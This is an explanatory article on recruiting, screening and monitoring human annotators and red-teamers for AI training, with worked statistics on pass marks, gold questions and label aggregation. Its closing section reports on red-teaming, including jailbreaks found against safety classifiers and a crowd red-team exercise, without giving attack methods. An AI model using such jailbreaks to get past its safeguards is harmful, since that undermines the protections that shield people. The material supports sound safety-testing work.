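Other projects set pass marks using Cohen's kappa. Annotators for *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle everyday value dilemmas, needed a master's degree, at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test, and a kappa above 0.75 against the reference answers when labeling 50 samples. After training, they took another 50-sample exam with nearly the same pass mark.

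*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, used a lower pass mark of 0.65. All 14 annotators passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. The qualification round may still have helped them learn the task, but it removed nobody, so it provides no evidence that those who passed were better than the people the project would have hired without it.

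A pass mark of 0.75 kappa isn't necessarily stricter than a mark of 0.65 on a different set of items. Kappa also varies by chance. On 50 items with two equally common answers, a rater whose true kappa is 0.75 will typically score about 0.09 above or below it, which is nearly the difference between the two marks.

### Whether people who pass are better raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the nearest thing to a control group for screening. OpenAI hired a second set of raters from the same vendors without giving them a screening test, and kept their work out of the training data to see whether InstructGPT would also appeal to people whose preferences had not shaped it. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did.

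The held-out raters agreed with one another more often than the screened raters did, giving the same answer 77.3% of the time (± 1.3 points) compared with 72.6% (± 1.5 points). The gap is larger than these margins would explain, and a screening test that rewarded agreement might be expected to produce the opposite result.

The comparison is only suggestive, though, because OpenAI did not assign people to the groups at random. The groups may have judged different outputs or worked from different versions of the instructions, which OpenAI revised during the project. The margins of error may also be too narrow if a few people in each group did much of the rating.

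More importantly, the screening test measured agreement with the researchers, while these figures measure agreement among the raters. Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, for example if they all miss a veiled insult. OpenAI had chosen people who noticed sensitive content and could speak for different groups, and such people may disagree more often because they see more to disagree about. To test whether the screening worked, OpenAI would have needed to give both groups the same items and compare their answers with a trusted key. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a vendor's unscreened recruits will inevitably give noisy answers.

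*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) made a more direct comparison on Mechanical Turk. (This is not the team that described Meta's Community Alignment dataset.) To find workers who could evaluate summaries reliably, the researchers started with people in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The first stage was a qualification task. Workers studied definitions and examples, then had to summarize the instructions in their own words. They read three documents, each with one summary, and rated each summary yes or no on six qualities, including grammar, faithfulness to the document, and coverage of its main points. The last document contained an attention check. To continue, workers had to pass the check and make no more than one mistake, judged against the researchers' ratings.

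Of 200 workers, 62 failed the attention check and another 112 made too many mistakes. The other 26 passed, 8 with no mistakes and 18 with one. This standard was very strict. If all 18 judgements on the test counted, a worker who agreed with the researchers 90% of the time on average had only a 45% chance of making at most one mistake.

The second stage was an endurance task that took about an hour. For each of ten documents, workers scored four summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they captured the important information. Anyone who finished all ten documents qualified, whatever scores they gave. Seven of the 26 never started and another seven dropped out, leaving 12 workers, or 6% of the original 200. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 per qualified worker.

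One of the 12 workers had submitted most of the tasks faster than a person could read the article, and agreed much less with the others. Removing this worker raised Krippendorff's alpha for the group from 0.40 to 0.45. The worker had passed two stages of screening despite appearing not to read, probably because the second stage tested only whether people finished.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 a new task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight of them finished it within a week, and their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 other workers who had met only the basic platform requirements. The difference is large enough that the screening almost certainly increased agreement, though some of it may come from practice or from the loss of the four who didn't finish. Eight workers supplied by CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers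 recruit vetted participants, reached 0.51, so a developer may be able to buy a similar pool without building its own test.

The screened workers' answers may still have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 questions from the new task and compared the workers' median scores with those of a group of experts. The correlation was only 0.03. For the CloudResearch workers it was 0.08, even though the two groups' scores correlated significantly with each other.

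In one case, a summary about a chief executive who rarely speaks to the press was paired with one that read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight". Raters were asked whether the first contained all the information in the second. The experts' median score was 1 out of 5, while the screened workers' was 5. It isn't obvious how careful readers could give a 5, though Zhang and colleagues classified this item as controversial.

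Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the screened raters' correlation with the experts because its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65. That seems oddly wide for 50 questions. A standard calculation that treats the questions as independent gives roughly −0.25 to 0.31, which would rule out a strong correlation. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' (interval 0.41 to 0.96), so the experts' answers were not just noise. The safest reading is that the screening produced people who agreed with each other, but nobody has shown they were right. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a separate check for correctness.

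Experts don't always agree with each other either. When three researchers in natural language processing took the endurance task, their alpha was 0.20, half that of the 12 workers. A developer choosing between these groups on agreement alone would have picked the workers, even though one of them probably wasn't reading.

### The arithmetic of a pass mark

The results of a test depend on its length, its pass mark, and how many good raters there were among the candidates. Suppose that a test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 15. A good candidate would agree with the key on 80% of a very large set of such questions, and a weak candidate on 60%. If p is this long-run rate, and each answer is independent, the probability of passing is

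P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 15 to 20

Here k is the number of correct answers, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 20 questions right. The good candidate passes 80% of the time and the weak candidate 13%.

A developer usually wants to know something else, which is how many of the people who pass are good. That depends on the base rate, the share of good candidates in the pool before the test. If the base rate is b, the answer is

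share good among those who pass = b × 0.80 / (b × 0.80 + (1 − b) × 0.13)

The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidates from a strong pool and 1,000 from a weak one.

| | 70% of candidates are good | 30% of candidates are good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good candidates who pass | 563 | 241 |
| Weak candidates who pass | 38 | 88 |
| Good candidates who fail | 137 | 59 |
| Weak candidates who fail | 262 | 612 |
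| Share good among those who pass | 94% | 73% |

Both columns use the same test, but more than a quarter of those who pass in the weak pool are weak raters. If only 10% of candidates were good, most of those who passed would be weak. So a developer who moves a test from a vetted vendor to an open platform and keeps the same pass mark should expect worse raters.

The test still improves the weak pool more, raising the share of good raters from 30% to 73%, compared with 70% to 94% in the strong pool. A third of the people it rejects from the strong pool are good raters whom the developer could have used.

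Developers don't know the base rate in advance, but the overall pass rate can help them estimate it. In this example, 60% of the strong pool pass, compared with 33% of the weak pool. If the pass rate falls suddenly and the test has not become harder, a larger share of the people who passed may be unqualified.

A short test is imprecise even when the questions are good. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical distance between someone's score and their long-run rate:

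standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of questions. For a good candidate taking 20 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, using a 95% confidence interval. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

The next table uses the weak pool, where 30% of candidates are good, and compares tests of different lengths.

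| Pass mark | Good candidates who pass | Weak candidates who pass | Share good among those who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 10 | 88% | 38% | 50% |
| 8 of 10 | 68% | 17% | 63% |
| 15 of 20 | 80% | 13% | 73% |
| 30 of 40 | 84% | 4% | 91% |
| 75 of 100 | 91% | 0.1% | Over 99% |

Several recent projects use ten-question tests, which are too short to separate a fairly good rater from a mediocre one. Such tests work better when the gap between good and weak candidates is wider than 20 points. The gap may be that wide when a test covers specialist knowledge, because a person who has never studied the subject may score far below 60%. Doubling the length of a 20-question test would probably cost a developer less than replacing weak raters after they had labelled thousands of items.

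Raising the pass mark is an easier way to improve the group who pass, but it rejects more good candidates. With a pass mark of 17 out of 20, about 92% of those who pass in the weak pool are good, but only 41% of the good candidates pass. Requiring a perfect score would pass only about 1% of the good candidates.

How strict to be depends on how much harm a weak rater can do. In the summarization project, OpenAI found that excluding data from workers with poorer agreement did not improve its reward model. This suggests that stricter selection can stop helping fairly soon, but it doesn't show that screening was unnecessary, because those workers had already passed the initial training. A high pass mark makes more sense when each item gets only one rating and a single mistake could put a dangerous answer into the training data.

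Allowing retakes effectively lowers the pass mark. If everyone who fails the 20-question test can try once more with new questions, a weak candidate's chance of passing rises from 13% to 24%. In the weak pool, the share of good raters among those who pass falls from 73% to 64%. These figures assume that candidates learn nothing between attempts. If the developer explains to candidates what they got wrong, some weak candidates will become good ones, and a retake may be worthwhile.

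When candidates must pass two separate 20-question tests, about 95% of those who pass both are good raters, but only 65% of good candidates pass both. A single 40-question test with a pass mark of 30 takes the same time and passes 84% of good candidates, while the share of good raters among those who pass is only slightly lower, at 91%. Combining the scores is usually better than requiring a pass on each test, because a strong result in one half can make up for bad luck in the other.

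These calculations assume that every question is equally difficult and every answer is independent. As with attention checks, one misunderstanding can cause several wrong answers, so 20 questions provide less information than 20 independent ones would. A developer should spread the questions across different rules and topics.

### Why people do worse after passing

People who pass a test will on average do somewhat worse on the real work than on the test, even if they try just as hard, because of regression to the mean. A test score reflects both ability and luck, such as whether the questions happened to suit the candidate. A pass mark selects for both, but the luck doesn't carry over to the job.

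In the 20-question example, people who pass from the strong pool average 83% on the test, but at work they will agree with the key about 79% of the time. In the weak pool, the average falls from 82% to 75%. The drop is larger because more of the people who passed are weak raters who scored well by chance.

Choosing the top scorers makes the effect stronger. More than 30 undergraduates applied to score student essays for *ICLE++* (2026), a dataset for research on automated essay grading. They attended training sessions and scored sample essays, and the researchers hired the six whose scores best matched the expected ones.

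Luck can inflate the scores of applicants selected this way. If 30 equally able applicants who each agree with the key 75% of the time took a 20-question test, the top six would average about 88% by chance alone, then return to 75% on the job. Real applicants differ in ability, so hiring the top six scorers should help, but by less than their scores imply. *ICLE++* also held another session to discuss the new annotators' mistakes and had two annotators grade every essay.

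A developer can correct for this by moving each score towards the average of the pool:

expected long-run rate = pool average + reliability × (score − pool average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose candidates' long-run rates of correct answers average 70%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A 20-question test adds random error with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Variances add, so reliability is 8² / (8² + 10²), or roughly 0.4. A candidate who scores 90% therefore probably has a long-run rate of about 78%. With 80 questions, random error falls to about 5 points and reliability rises to about 0.7, so the same score would suggest a rate of about 84%.

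A developer who compares raters' qualification scores with their first few weeks of work, without correcting for luck in the test, may think that the raters have become careless. Part of the fall, and possibly all of it, would have happened even if they had stayed just as careful. A fairer baseline would come from giving everyone who passed a second set of questions before they start work, and using the results only for later comparison. Luck in the second set played no part in their selection, so their average on it should be close to what they can keep up.

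## Checking raters while they work

Developers can check raters while they work by hiding gold questions among the items, giving some items to several raters, or inspecting samples of finished work. If raters overlap on enough items, developers can also estimate each rater's error rate without knowing the right answers.

### Gold questions

How much gold questions (real items with known answers) reveal about a rater depends on how hard they are.

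Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, used easy gold questions in a study of how long people take to answer different kinds of question. Prolific participants saw lists of words. In one format, they picked the most positive word and labelled it positive or negative. In the other, they ranked the whole list and marked where the positive words ended. Each format had 25 questions, with gold questions at positions 1, 2, 11, 12 and 21 so that the researchers could see whether attention faded. The gold lists were pairs such as "happy" and "sad". The researchers excluded the data of any participant who got even one gold question wrong.

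Of 101 people who had already passed a check on the instructions, 83 were kept in the first format and only 63 in the second. Most people contributed to both, so the difference probably has more to do with the ranking format than with carelessness. For example, ranking "bad" and "horrible" correctly means putting "bad" higher while leaving both words on the negative side of the line. Someone who gets each gold question right 96% of the time will miss at least one of five about 18% of the time, and someone who is right 91% of the time will do so 38% of the time. The researchers excluded almost exactly these shares of people, so occasional slips by attentive participants could account for all the exclusions. Losing some good participants does little harm in a 20-minute study of response times, but the same exclusion rule would be bad for a project that needs its raters for months.

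Longer projects need more gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb, from research on tasks such as estimating prices, that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A rater with 400 labels would get 20 gold questions, and one with 10,000 would get 100. The gold share falls from 5% to 1%, which saves money, but according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can collectively identify a few gold questions in a large batch and take extra care only on those. Reusing a small set makes this easier because workers notice the repeats.

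An older paper, *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011), used a much higher share of gold questions, which made up 20% of the 50 quick comparisons in each Mechanical Turk task. The researchers generated them automatically from comparisons on which earlier users had overwhelmingly agreed. Their first experiments had produced many apparently random answers, mostly from a few people, and they report that gold questions helped them recognise and greatly reduce cheating. They also capped each person's daily work and required a good approval record, so the gold questions may not account for all of the improvement.

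Gold questions may improve work even when nobody fails them, because raters who know they exist have a reason to treat every item as a possible test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) takes this approach, aiming to prevent bad labels rather than repair them later. A developer can also train raters by showing them the right answer after a miss, though that question can then no longer be used to test them.

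*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that when the developer writes the answers to gold questions, the questions measure how closely raters agree with the developer. That is appropriate if raters are supposed to apply the developer's standard. If the project is collecting people's own preferences, the only fair gold questions are those nearly everyone would answer the same way, and these mostly detect inattention.

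### Several ratings of the same item

Giving several raters the same items and comparing their answers is a way to check them without an answer key. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an inexpensive version. Most comparisons went to one labeler, but 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. OpenAI used the agreement rates as a rough measure of quality and showed labelers the cases on which they had disagreed. Its researchers occasionally did the task too, and the company dismissed the lowest performers over the course of the project.

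Overlap can also improve the labels. Single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. Where enough people had judged the same comparison, the most common answer among three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

That gain may understate the value of extra ratings, because the researchers disagreed with each other and so must sometimes have been wrong. If the researchers were always right and the labelers made independent mistakes, the majority of three labelers who are each right 72% of the time would be right 81% of the time. If researchers and labelers were instead all right 83% of the time, with independent mistakes, any two of them would agree about 72% of the time. The majority of three labelers would then agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to what OpenAI found, but would be right 92% of the time. Adding two labelers would therefore raise accuracy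 by 9 percentage points but agreement with a researcher by only 6. This is only one possible explanation, since real comparisons differ in difficulty.

OpenAI still usually collected one label per comparison, because it wanted to cover as many comparisons as possible. Other projects have several raters label the same item and discard items on which they disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, had a small group of PhD students annotate its test set and removed the 15% of samples on which they could not reach consensus. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, which overstates how well the annotators agreed on the original task if it was calculated after the removals. Discarding contested items also removes close comparisons from the test, so a reward model may score better on it than in real use.

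### Inspecting finished batches

Inspection means checking a sample of completed work to decide whether to accept the rest. *MULTIWORLDBENCH* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested video models that generate a Minecraft world as two players see it. Annotators watched pairs of videos and chose the better one on a specific point, such as whether a building stayed the same after both players had looked away. They could also choose "tie" or "cannot judge". Three annotators assessed each of the 300 comparisons, after 30 practice trials in which the researchers went over their mistakes.

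The researchers inspected a random 20% of each batch, checking whether each answer followed the instructions and whether the video supported it. If more than 10% of the inspected answers were wrong, a different annotator redid the whole batch, but the original annotator kept the job.

Xu and colleagues don't give the batch size, which matters a lot. In a batch of 100, the inspector would see 20 answers, and three mistakes would trigger relabelling.

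| Wrong answers in a batch of 100 | Chance of relabelling |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 82% |

A batch with twice the permitted error rate would pass inspection almost one time in five. Larger batches would make the rule more reliable, but each false alarm would waste more work. Inspectors who can see the annotator's answer may also tend to accept it, so it is safer for them to answer first and compare afterwards.

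### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Majority voting counts everyone equally, even when the overlap shows that some raters are much better than others. The standard remedy is a model that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, originally for errors in patients' records. It assumes that every item has a true answer that nobody can observe, and that every rater has a table of error probabilities, called a confusion matrix. One rater's table might look like this:

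| True answer | Rater answers "harmful" | Rater answers "harmless" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 70% | 30% |
| Harmless | 5% | 95% |

A rater who votes "harmful" on 70% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones misses many harmful responses but rarely raises a false alarm. A "harmful" vote from this rater is strong evidence, because it is 14 times as likely when the response is harmful as when it is harmless (0.70 / 0.05). A "harmless" vote is only about three times as likely when the response is harmless as when it is harmful (0.95 / 0.30), a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

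If the developer knew the true answers, filling in the tables would be a matter of counting. If the developer knew the tables, Bayes's rule would give the probability of each true answer. Write π(k) for the share of items whose true answer is k, and Cⱼ(k, l) for the probability that rater j answers l when the truth is k. Then, for an item on which rater j answered lⱼ,

P(truth is k, given the answers) ∝ π(k) × C₁(k, l₁) × C₂(k, l₂) × C₃(k, l₃) …

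The developer knows neither, so the algorithm estimates them in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, used this procedure:

1. Take a first guess at the true answer to each item, usually the majority answer.
2. Compare each rater's answers with those guesses to estimate the rater's error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item.
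4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle or the algorithm reaches a fixed number of rounds.

This procedure uses expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models that contain hidden quantities. Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable under the model as the previous round did. EM can still converge on a solution that is not the best one, so it helps to run it from several starting points.

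Suppose that three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever answer is true, and that they answer A, B and B. With A and B equally likely beforehand, the two possibilities compare as follows:

if the truth is A: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

if the truth is B: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The odds favour A by 4 to 1, even though most raters chose B. When the algorithm next updates the error tables, it counts this item as 80% A and 20% B, so the first rater is credited with 0.8 of a correct answer and each of the others with 0.2.

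The algorithm can start without any information that the first rater is better. Over many items, the first rater will agree with the majority 82% of the time, and each of the others 76%. The algorithm therefore gives the first rater a little more weight, which changes some of its guesses and widens the gap. Once its estimates are good, it will follow the first rater even when the other two both disagree, and will be right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for majority voting with the same three raters.

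*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared methods of combining annotators' votes in a simulation with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid and Skene's model recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage fell to about three points when no annotators were adversarial, and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. A simpler method that gave each annotator a single weight barely improved on majority voting. The simulation drew each vote independently, as Dawid and Skene's model assumes, so these are best-case results.

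One variant, GLAD, gives each rater one ability score and each item a difficulty score. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when some items are inherently harder than others. GLAD can't represent a rater who makes one kind of mistake more than another. Another variant, MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, is designed for careless raters. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the right answer or ignores the item and answers out of habit, for instance by always choosing the response on the left. The algorithm estimates how often each rater answers out of habit and what the habit is.

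All these methods need some outside information to determine which raters are accurate. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that in two-answer tasks, swapping the true answers and adjusting each rater's error rates to match fits the data equally well, so a group of good raters looks the same as a group that is nearly always wrong. An analyst can rule out the second possibility by assuming that a particular rater does better than chance, or by adding gold answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled items as a starting point when combining labels from two language models. Outside information is especially important with only two raters, because when they disagree, the votes alone can't show which one is wrong.

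### When raters share a mistake

Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent once the true answer is known. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) formally states the assumption that a rater's answer depends on the item only through its true label, and that each rater behaves the same way throughout. The basic model therefore does not account for items that are hard for everyone or for raters who tire.

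Raters' errors are plausibly independent when they are slips. As *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains, they are not independent when the item's content causes them. If several raters take sarcasm literally or trust a confident tone, they will all misjudge the same responses.

Suppose that three raters are each right 70% of the time, but two of them have misread the guidelines in the same way and always give the same answer. Their two votes are really one. The model will nevertheless conclude that both are right every time, since raters who made independent errors would sometimes disagree. The third rater matches them 58% of the time, so the model puts that rater's accuracy at 58%. A developer who removed the lowest scorer would lose the only person with an independent opinion. (A minority whose views differ from everyone else's can look inaccurate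 for a similar reason.)

Knowing each rater's true accuracy would not solve the problem of correlated errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a case with three language models as judges, two of which share training data and prompts. Even with the correct error rates for each judge, a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label because it counts the two related judges' agreement as separate evidence. If errors can depend on each other in any way, no method can guarantee a better result than the most accurate single labeler, according to *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023). For example, combining labels cannot improve accuracy when all the labelers always give the same answer.

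With four raters, a developer can look for signs of correlated errors by fitting the model to each group of three and checking whether each rater's estimated accuracy is the same across groups. In experiments with software classifiers, *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) found that error correlations were small when these estimates were consistent and large when they were not. Four raters who all made the same mistake would still pass. To find that kind of error, someone has to compare their answers with a gold question or an expert's judgement.

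### Chatbot users as raters

Gold questions and overlap both require the developer to choose the items. The developer can't do this when chatbot users act as raters, for example by picking the better of two answers from ChatGPT. Users know what they wanted from their question, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully, and nobody else rates the same pair.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, proposed getting the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model more often, while someone clicking at random will choose each half the time. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

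probability of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, and a half-attentive user 62%. The method uses EM to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, then estimates each person's likely attentiveness from their past choices. It doesn't need the content of the questions or answers.

The developer needs to know something about μ to judge whether a user is paying attention. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or mostly guessing (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs.

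The researchers tested the method on simulated users, not real people. In the main experiments, 400 simulated users each judged 50 pairs. When a user was attentive, a reward model made the choice. Otherwise, the choice was random. The researchers then kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on their choices with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Across four settings, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%.

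The benefit depended on a gap between the two models that produced the answers:

| μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, users who seemed most attentive | Win rate, filtering on true attentiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When both answers came from the same model, careful and careless users looked alike, so the filter had no effect. Pairing models of very different quality makes the service worse for users, who regularly see an answer from the much weaker model.

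Fifty choices also provide fairly little information about one person. At μ = 0.74, the standard error of a user's share of choices is about 7 percentage points, so the method can usually distinguish a fully attentive user from a random clicker, but not from a half-attentive one. Real users would be harder to assess than simulated ones. A careful reader who asks easy questions that both models answer well will choose the stronger model about half the time, and a careful reader who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers may do the same. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar questions, which would help with the first problem but not the second.

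### Whether removing weak raters helps

OpenAI's summarization team tried several ways of filtering its data and found that they generally made the reward model less accurate. The team saw no improvement from leaving out workers with poorer agreement or comparisons on which labelers reported low confidence, even though the low-confidence labels were less useful than the others.

A rough calculation shows why weak labels can be worth keeping. Call the amount by which a rater beats guessing their edge, so that someone who is right 80% of the time on two-way comparisons has an edge of 0.30. If a reward model has to learn many faint patterns from labels with random errors, the edges add up in its favour, while the noise grows with the square root of the number of labels:

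strength of the signal = sum of the edges / √(number of labels)

If a label's edge is its accuracy minus 50%, a thousand labels with 80% accuracy have a total edge of 300, which gives 300 / √1,000, or 9.5. Adding 500 labels with 70% accuracy raises the result to 10.3, but adding 500 with 60% accuracy instead lowers it to 9.0. In this model, adding weaker labels always helps if their edge is at least half that of the labels the developer already has.

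OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers 73% of the time on average, an edge of 0.23 over chance. The break-even point would therefore be between 61% and 62%. The least proficient labelers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. By this estimate, even their labels were slightly better than nothing, which fits what *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports.

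Raters who click at random do no better than chance, so removing them should help. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) supports this with a simulation of 100 annotators labelling images, of whom 20 were always right and 80 guessed. A training method that gave less weight to annotators whose labels fitted badly reached 82.5% accuracy, as good as identifying and removing all 80 guessers. An earlier method had reached 77.7% in the same setup. Real pools rarely consist only of perfect raters and guessers, and it is harder to decide whether to remove the people in between.

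Developers can also guard against weak raters by paying for repeat ratings, but each repeat means one fewer new item gets rated. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found, in theory and in experiments, that labelling many items once is better than labelling a few items several times if worker quality is above a threshold and new items are cheap. This supports OpenAI's decision to collect mostly single labels for training. The finding applies less well to a test set, where a wrong label can make a good model look bad and extra items may be scarce.

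Filtering can matter more when the extra data come from uncontrolled sources. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports almost no improvement from adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set. Performance rose steadily when the developers curated the pairs using both human and AI judgement, and 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a smaller test in customer support, a language model removed 14.3% of the examples that human support agents had annotated. The system then found relevant material more often (recall rose by 3.8 percentage points) and cited it slightly better, but the helpfulness and correctness of its answers did not change significantly. Both projects show that bad data can be worth removing, but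 they selected examples, not people, so they don't show that a rater's average score is a good way to find bad data.

A developer can keep a weak rater's old labels and still stop paying for new ones. In the calculation above, a label with an edge of 0.30 carries about four times as much information as one with an edge of 0.15, so if both cost the same, the developer should give the next batch to the better rater. OpenAI's policy of dismissing its weakest labelers is therefore compatible with its finding that discarding such labelers' data brought no benefit.

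## Choosing red-team participants

Gold questions and overlapping ratings depend on several people answering the same question. Red-teamers mostly write their own prompts, so a developer usually has no answer key and no other person's attempt at the same task to compare with theirs.

Average performance also matters less in red-teaming than in rating. Someone who gets a chatbot to swear nine times out of ten may teach its developer nothing new, while someone who fails for a week may then find a fault serious enough to delay the release. Suppose two groups of 20 people look for such a fault. In the first, each person has a 5% chance of finding it. In the second, 19 people have a 1% chance and one has an 81% chance, so the average is also 5%. If people work independently, the first group has a 64% chance of finding the fault and the second has an 84% chance. For a given average, unequal skill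 always improves the chance that somebody succeeds. Screening out people with poor averages may therefore exclude the person most likely to find a serious fault.

When red-teamers work hard and find nothing, the developer may simply have recruited the wrong people. Anthropic ran into this problem while testing safeguards that block questions about weapons. It pays members of a "bug bounty" programme to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. For one version of the safeguards, no method from the programme got every question answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

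A developer could first test candidates on an older model and check their findings against its known faults, though that list would be incomplete. Someone who finds none of the known faults probably won't find subtler ones. However, this test favours people who attack in familiar ways, and the developer may already have plenty of them.

### Anthropic's early crowd

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in unusual detail. The company recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, without knowing what specialist knowledge they had. Participants talked with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. After each turn, they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic randomly assigned them to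 models of three sizes and four types, such as a plain language model and one trained with human feedback. They did not know which model they were attacking.

About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of about 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else.

Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and some of them reused one sentence, changing only a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues call this low-quality data and say the pay gave workers an incentive to produce it. The number of conversations a worker completes is therefore a poor guide to skill, since templates make them quick to produce. Trust and safety professionals had advised the team to pay for time instead of setting quotas. Anthropic did so when it later hired Upwork workers to review the attacks, paying them at least $20 an hour.

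The dataset of nearly 39,000 attacks had large gaps. The models had been trained partly on computer code, but Anthropic saw no attacks that tried to make them write harmful programs. Its own staff, testing the models informally, also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that recruiting more domain experts might have helped. Mentioning code in the instructions might also have helped, but they had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity.

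### Separating the person from the target

If the best red-teamers happen to attack one model more than another, that model will look weaker than it is. Ganguli and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a linear mixed model, a regression that estimates the effect of each person alongside the effects of everything else. In simplified form, it is

result of an attack = target + intent + platform + person + chance

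The result is either the worker's own rating or a separate AI model's score for the most harmful reply in the conversation. "Target" is the size and type of the model under attack. "Intent" is how harmful the worker's plan was, judged from a short description written beforehand. "Platform" is Mechanical Turk or Upwork. The "person" term is how much better or worse someone does than the average worker, after accounting for the other terms in the equation.

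Much like the correction for luck in qualification scores, the model moves each person's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when there are few attacks to go on:

estimated person effect = raw difference from average × n / (n + r)

Here n is the number of attacks by that person, and r is the variance between attacks by the same person divided by the variance between people. If r were 9, someone with one set of five attacks would keep 36% of their raw difference, while someone with 600 attacks would keep 99%. This keeps a beginner from topping the ranking after a few lucky attacks.

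Workers' estimated effectiveness at getting harmful replies varied widely. Controlling for these differences, and for the prolific workers, did not significantly change the main results. Models trained with human feedback were still harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other types showed no clear trend.

This method requires each person to attack several targets, or at least random assignment of people to targets. If one person attacks only model A and another attacks only model B, a difference in their results could come from either the people or the models. The equation also gives each person a single skill level across all targets, so someone who had ordinary results on 11 of the 12 combinations of size and type, but was the only person to break the twelfth, would look ordinary overall.

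Statistical control may make the comparison between models fair, but it can't add ideas that nobody tried, so the coverage of possible harms may still be narrow. The prolific workers may also have influenced the scoring, because the AI model that scored replies learned from workers' choices of the more harmful reply. The people who made the most choices presumably shaped it most.

### Disagreement about what counts as success

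Estimates of a red-teamer's skill also depend on who decides whether an attack worked. Ganguli and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 attacks, half on each of two large models, and had three reviewers rate each attack's success on the scale the original worker had used.

| Who rated | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Five points | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Yes or no (3 or 4 counts as yes) | 0.49 |
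| Three reviewers only | Yes or no | 0.55 |

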